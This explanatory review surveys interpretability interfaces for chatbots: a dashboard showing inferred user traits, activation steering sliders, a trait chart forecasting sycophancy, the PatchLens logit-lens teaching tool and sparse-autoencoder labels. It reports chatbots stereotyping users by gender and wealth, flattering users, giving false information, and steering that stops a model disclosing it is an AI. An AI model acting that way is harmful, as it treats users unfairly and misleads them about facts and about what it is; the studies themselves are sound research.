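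The dashboard could be wrong about a user and still accurately show how the model represented that user. One man, who had never mentioned his gender, kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model was treating him as a woman. Without the dashboard, he would have seen only the strange suggestions, and any explanation the chatbot gave for them might well have been made up.

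Nearly half of the participants found biased behaviour, many of them by changing a setting and comparing the answers. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he set his wealth to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days, which Chen and colleagues had not expected. Three participants got longer or more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

A user could run a similar test by typing "I am a man" and then "I am a woman", but she would first have to suspect that gender mattered. She would also learn how the model treats a stated fact, not an assumption it had inferred from her wording. The dashboard gives her a reason to suspect that gender matters and a quick way to test it. However, the researchers chose how strongly to change the model's internal state. With wealth set to low, the chatbot told a user that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although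 it had suggested some before. That change may have been larger than any that occurs in an ordinary conversation, so the answer doesn't show that poorer users would normally be told the same thing.

The dashboard raised some participants' trust in the chatbot and lowered others'. Ten participants tied their trust to whether the chatbot's inferences about them were right, and some trusted it less after seeing it stereotype people. Five found the readings uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. Participants were still more willing to use the dashboard again than the plain chat window. One said that if the chatbot was always going to make such inferences, she would rather be able to see and adjust them.

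### Sliders compared with prompts

Five participants in the dashboard study said, without being asked, that they preferred its controls to typing out their details. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) directly compared the two. Their tools let the user change the model's internal state but don't display it. In one version, the user sets a slider between −100 (budget) and 100 (luxury), and the software adds a matching amount of a "cost" direction to the model's activations. A second version sets the value beforehand from her choices between paired answers, and a third adjusts it as she comments on the replies.

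Fourteen people rated their own preferences on a scale from 1 to 10, then used all three, and an ordinary chatbot, to plan gifts, holidays, restaurant visits and meals. The researchers measured the preference expressed in each reply by comparing it with Yelp reviews, for instance of cheap and expensive places. Replies matched people's ratings moderately well with steering (a correlation of 0.44) and hardly matched them with prompts alone (0.11).

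Yet participants were not significantly more satisfied with the steered chatbots, and did not feel more in control. The ordinary chatbot, which Bo and colleagues call a relatively weak baseline, gave people no help in describing what they wanted. Steering should help more with preferences that people hold steadily but struggle to put into words than with those they can usually state, such as wanting a cheap restaurant.

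Users also still had to correct a bad setting by prompting. One participant's paired choices set the slider to −75, well towards the budget end, and she had to keep typing requests for "reputable or designer options". Another objected that nobody could tell what a number on the slider meant, since she and the chatbot might understand the word beside it differently. *DimSteer* (October 2026) describes a writing tool that automatically finds and labels the dimensions for its sliders. Sixteen people compared it with prompting the same model. Automatic dimensions could offer writers choices they hadn't thought of, but they also make sliders harder to interpret, because the user depends on the software for the label as well as the setting.

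### More trust without better prediction

People who design their own chatbots write a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation. They often can't foresee how the prompt will make the chatbot behave. For example, an instruction to be supportive may produce a chatbot that agrees with everything. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a chart that forecasts a chatbot's traits from the model's activations before anyone talks to it.

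For each of eight traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), they had a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answer questions under opposite instructions. They averaged the activations for each side and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction $b$ for the trait. If $a$ is the activation at the end of the user's system prompt, the trait's score is

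$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert}$$

Suppose the direction for empathy is (3, 4), which has length 5. A prompt with activation (2, 1) scores (6 + 4) / 5 = 2, and one with activation (−2, 1) scores (−6 + 4) / 5 = −0.4. After rescaling, each score becomes a wedge in a circular chart, with longer wedges for stronger traits. The chart would show the chatbot with the first prompt as empathetic and the one with the second as slightly unempathetic.

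Eighty people recruited online designed a chatbot for emotional support and talked to it for up to ten minutes. Forty-two saw the chart, and the other 38 saw only a list of traits with definitions. Those who saw the chart reported more trust in their chatbot afterwards (5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale), but they were no more confident than the others that they could predict its unintended behaviour. The two groups revised their prompts about equally often (1.64 prompts per person with the chart, 1.58 without), and their chatbots had similar trait scores. Those who saw the chart still rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness.

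The trust result is fragile. It was the only significant difference among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers, and it was barely significant ($p = 0.042$). Trust did not rise significantly more in one group than in the other during the study, so part of the gap may have existed before anyone saw the chart.

If the effect is real, it is concerning. A person who trusts a chatbot more, but is no better at foreseeing when it will flatter or mislead her, is more likely to rely on it too much than she was without the chart. Karny and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that people trusted the system because they had seen measurable evidence of how their prompts affected it, and that this supports informed consent. Their argument depends on the scores being accurate. To check them, the team had another model write prompts that asked for each trait at five strengths, and tested whether the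 scores rose accordingly. The scores tracked the requested strength well for empathy and formality but poorly for hallucination, where requested strength explained only 34 percent of the variation. This check compared the scores with what the prompts asked for, so it does not show whether they predict what the chatbot later does.

The paper also reports that people misjudged 11 of 15 traits. They made these forecasts before seeing the chart, and the researchers marked them against the chart's own scores, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the chart. Participants made no second forecast after seeing the chart, so the study measured how confident people felt about predicting, but not whether the chart made their predictions more accurate. A direct test would ask both groups to predict the chatbot's replies to new messages and then compare the predictions with the actual replies.

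One participant's experience suggests that the chart can be informative. She had asked for honesty and saw on the chart that honesty had little weight, but she continued the conversation, and the chatbot gave her false information.

### Reading a model layer by layer

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built *PatchLens* to teach people how a language model arrives at its next word. A language model passes text through a stack of layers and normally turns its internal numbers into a choice of word only after the last layer. PatchLens uses the logit lens, which applies that final step at every layer, so a reader can see which word each layer's state comes closest to. It shows the results in a grid, with a row for each piece of the prompt and a column for each layer.

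Users can also do activation patching by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's. The model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". If the user drags in a layer 20 cell from the same prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the answer changes to "Paris". This shows that the model uses the information in that cell, whereas the logit lens alone shows only that the information is present.

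In an early workshop, 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens through program code. To test whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers, one student wrote a prompt that paired man with woman, king with queen and actor with actress, and ended with "pilot". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot", so someone reading only the finished answer would not have seen "steward". The student wasn't sure how to draw a general conclusion from this, and one prompt can't support one.

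In the main trial, 61 people with no formal background in AI used either PatchLens with a 70-billion-parameter model or Transformer Explainer, a popular web page that illustrates the parts of GPT-2, a much smaller model.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions right, of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Own rating of understanding, of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
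| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

The knowledge scores don't show which tool taught more, because the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. People who used PatchLens rated their understanding above their measured accuracy on six of nine topics, compared with one of nine for people who used Transformer Explainer. Lincroft and colleagues did not test these gaps statistically, but they are in the same direction as the trust result for the trait chart.

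The clearest difference was in what people tried. PatchLens users wrote 78 prompts from scratch, and some were sensible experiments. One person typed "Earlier I told you my favorite kind of pet" and asked the model to complete the thought, which tests whether it has access to anything beyond the prompt. However, PatchLens does more than Transformer Explainer to encourage this. It shows nothing until users run a prompt, and its tutorial suggests trying their own, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example on the screen.

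Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, also tried to help beginners, by having a model describe the results of several interpretability methods in words. They tested the tool on 18 computer science undergraduates. Those new to language models answered 95 percent of the comprehension questions correctly, and the most experienced answered all of them correctly. Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap as a sign that the tool made the analyses easier for beginners to understand. The study can't show this, because participants got nearly all the questions right and no group tried to answer them without the written descriptions.

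### Whether the labels are right

All these displays depend on words that a person or program has attached to the activations. A sparse autoencoder's features are named after the inputs that activate them most, and a user who sees such a name on a slider will expect the slider to produce more of what the name describes.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a feature whose label described when it was active but not what steering it would do. The label, "AI self-disclaimer", came from the inputs that activated the feature most strongly. Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5 percent of its answers to questions about its identity. When the researchers turned the feature up, the model gave fewer disclaimers and began to sound like a contemplative philosopher, though often an incoherent one. At the highest setting, the disclaimers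 disappeared. In another model, steering a similar feature in the opposite direction replaced the disclaimer with fluent answers that used a collective "we".

The dashboard and the trait chart avoid part of this problem because their makers chose a characteristic first and then looked for a direction that matched it. That direction may still capture something else. Chen and colleagues dropped a non-binary category for gender after finding that their data conflated it with sexual orientation. They also used separate directions for reading and for control, because the directions that were best for reading gender were less effective at changing the answers. When a user saw "female" on the dashboard and pinned "male", the change was therefore made along a different direction from the one used for the reading.

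Better labels can make controls work better. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by matching them to the tags on online forum posts. Steering with these features beat earlier results for sparse autoencoders, though prompting still did better overall. When the researchers strengthened a feature labelled as ornithology and asked for the history of Walt Disney, the model described him as "a rather plain, mousey-looking bird". The label was accurate, but the steering would have spoiled the answer for a user who wanted to know about Disney. In a small trial, Danish students rated steered text so that the researchers could compare their ratings with those of an AI judge. The trial did not test the effect of showing people internal states.

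### Who took part, and with which models

Of the 19 people who tried the dashboard, 16 were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology, so they may have been unusually willing to experiment on a chatbot. The people recruited online for the trait chart and PatchLens were closer to ordinary users, although the PatchLens trial accepted only people with at least a moderate interest in how such systems work. The team that built each tool also ran its trial. Each participant used the tool in a single session, and enthusiasm for a new display may fade with longer use.

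The teams all worked with open models, and the dashboard, the sliders and the trait chart ran on small ones. Some of the philosophy students doubted that the logit lens applied to their questions, because the model they used wasn't the kind of assistant they knew. Users of a closed commercial chatbot could have a dashboard like this only if the company that runs it provided one, and the company would decide which internal states they saw.
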